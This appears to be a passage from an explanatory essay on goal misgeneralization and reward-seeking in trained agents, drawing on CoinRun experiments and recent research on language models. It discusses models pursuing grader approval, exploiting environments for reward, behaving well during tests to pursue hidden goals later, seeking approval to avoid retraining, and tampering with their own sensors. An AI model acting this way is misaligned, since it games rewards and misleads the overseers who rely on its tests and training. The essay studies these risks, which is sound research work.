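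Even a reliable gap would be consistent with several goals. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid retraining that could change some other goal. Both models would respond to their beliefs about the grader, and Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. The contrastive test distinguishes following the grader from following users or developers, just as moving the coin distinguished two goals in CoinRun. Distinguishing between motives for following the grader would require another test, such as one in which the model believes its score can no longer affect its training.

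### Varied training and general strategies

Varying the coin's position made CoinRun agents more likely to pursue the coin, as intended, but more varied training may also make agents more likely to seek reward itself. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which pressures in reinforcement learning make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

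A much simpler calculation conveys the idea of selection. Suppose a trait appears in a share $p$ of a model's attempts, with average reward $r_1$ when it appears and $r_0$ when it doesn't. The expected reward is $pr_1+(1-p)r_0$. If training adjusts the log-odds $z$ of the trait by gradient ascent, the slope is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_0\big]=p(1-p)\,(r_1-r_0).$$

The trait spreads if attempts that show it get more reward than those that don't, whether or not the designers want it. A rare trait spreads slowly at first because the factor $p(1-p)$ makes the slope about 25 times smaller at $p=0.01$ than at $p=0.5$. How often the model shows the trait before training therefore matters a great deal.

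The variety of training environments affects how $r_1$ compares with $r_0$. In an invented example, training has 1,000 rounds, split equally among several environments. A trick that works in only one environment succeeds with probability $0.9\,n/(n+50)$ after $n$ rounds of practice there. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks, succeeds with probability only $0.6\,n/(n+50)$, but rounds in every environment count as practice.

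| Environments | Rounds in each | Success of special tricks | Success of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 72% | 57% |
| 10 | 100 | 60% | 57% |
| 20 | 50 | 45% | 57% |
| 50 | 20 | 26% | 57% |

An agent trained in a few environments learns tricks specific to them, but with many environments it gets too little practice at any one trick. Variety therefore favors general strategies, which include both pursuing the grader's approval and doing what the user wants. These two strategies earn different rewards only when the grader misjudges what the user wants, so those cases determine which one the agent learns. If a difference in about 0.9% of levels was enough to make CoinRun agents pursue the coin, occasional grader errors might be enough to make a language model pursue the grader's approval. This is a guess from very different systems, but it suggests that the grader's accuracy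 matters as much as the variety of the tasks.

### Whether there is an objective inside

Researchers disagree about whether "inner objective" is a useful term for such agents. Some, building on Hubinger and colleagues' definitions, locate the risk in a goal that the system represents internally and uses to choose actions. They mainly argue that such a goal would direct all of the system's abilities in untested situations. A system with a wrong goal might even behave well during tests in order to pursue that goal later. A system that acts on a collection of habits could also fail in new situations, but its failures would be less likely to be part of a plan.

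Generalization-focused accounts describe how behavior extends from training inputs to new ones, without referring to an internal goal. Their supporters can point out that nobody has located a goal, in the required sense, inside a large model, whereas it is easy to move the coin in CoinRun and record what the agent does. The CoinRun results also offer some support. Each agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which predicted future reward and helped train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value a location, so it is hard to say which of these is the agent's objective.

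Proponents of the objective-focused view reply that a record of past behavior does not predict anything by itself. To predict that the agent will also run past coins in levels nobody has built, we have to summarize its behavior, and the summary "it goes right" effectively describes a goal. Proponents of the generalization-focused view can accept this summary without believing that anything inside the agent corresponds to it. The disagreement then matters in practice mainly for systems that might behave differently when they detect a test, because their behavior in tests could be a poor guide to their behavior elsewhere, and evidence about their internal goals would provide additional information.

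Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence of this internal kind from Anthropic, which found that its model Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit for reward from those that are harder. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. This shows that a representation of the grader influences what the model does, but not that the model scores its options by the grader's approval, which the strict definition of an objective would require.

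Several proposals lie between the two accounts. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if some goal explains the agent's behavior better than a fixed rule without one. Højmark and colleagues require that a reward-seeker represent its grader, but they measure only behavior. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing language models by the computations that influence their actions in particular contexts and gain or lose influence through training. In these terms, a model could have a pattern of reasoning about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation, and we would not need to ask which single objective it truly has.

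*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* keeps the distinction between inner and outer misalignment for agents with an actor and a critic, and relates it to how strongly rewards shape the agent's desires. With too little shaping, a mistaken desire can persist. With too much, the agent can come to desire whatever the reward function mistakenly rewards. The essay argues that this has little to do with ordinary overfitting. More training levels usually fix overfitting, but in CoinRun an agent trained on 100,000 levels still ran past the coin.

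A more radical position is that an inner objective can never equal the outer one, so it makes no sense to ask for a match. The outer reward $R(s)$ depends on the state $s$ of the environment. The agent has access only to an internal representation $m(s)$ that it builds from its observations, so any objective it has must be a function $U(m)$ of that representation. On this view, even an ideal CoinRun agent aims to activate its coin detector rather than to touch a coin.

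The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because two objectives can match without being the same function. We can compare $R(s)$ with the combined function $U(m(s))$ to see whether they rank policies the same way or share a best policy. The inner objectives in Cases 3 to 5 were also functions of different data from the outer loss, but for some distributions the two had the same minimizer.

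The objection does identify another way a match can fail. If a new level contains gold-colored decorations that activate the coin detector, the agent will chase them, even if $U$ is exactly what its designers would have chosen. A capable agent might also find that it can activate the detector directly, for instance by tampering with its camera. It has a reason to do this if it judges plans by the detector's future activity, but not if it uses its current representation to judge whether a plan leads to a coin, because it can then foresee that tampering produces no coin. The two kinds of agent would behave identically during training, when they have no way to tamper.

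### How much of the statistics applies

The identification argument applies to trained agents almost unchanged, because it holds for deep networks as well as straight lines. The learned objective also still depends on the training distribution. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels changed what the agents pursued, just as changing the inputs changed the best line through a parabola in Case 2. To run a test similar to the reweighting in that case, researchers can change where the coin is, or what the model believes about its grader, and see whether its behavior changes. The result may depend on whether they then retrain the model, as with the interventions in Case 6.

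Case 2 also relied on a known class of models. Every candidate was a straight line, so we could be sure we had overlooked no other explanation. We have no complete list of the goals an agent might have. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level instead of moving right. Langosco and colleagues needed extra experiments to favor moving right, and they could run them only because they had thought of the wall as a possible goal.

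We also cannot compute the minimizer. The agent's final weights depend on the random seed and the order of events during training, and its own choices affect which data it sees. Once a CoinRun agent runs straight to the end of each level, it rarely visits other places where it could have learned something different. In Case 3 we could calculate the effect of rescaled inputs before any test, but we have no formula for the CoinRun agent's policy into which we could substitute a new distribution. Researchers had to move the coins and count the outcomes.
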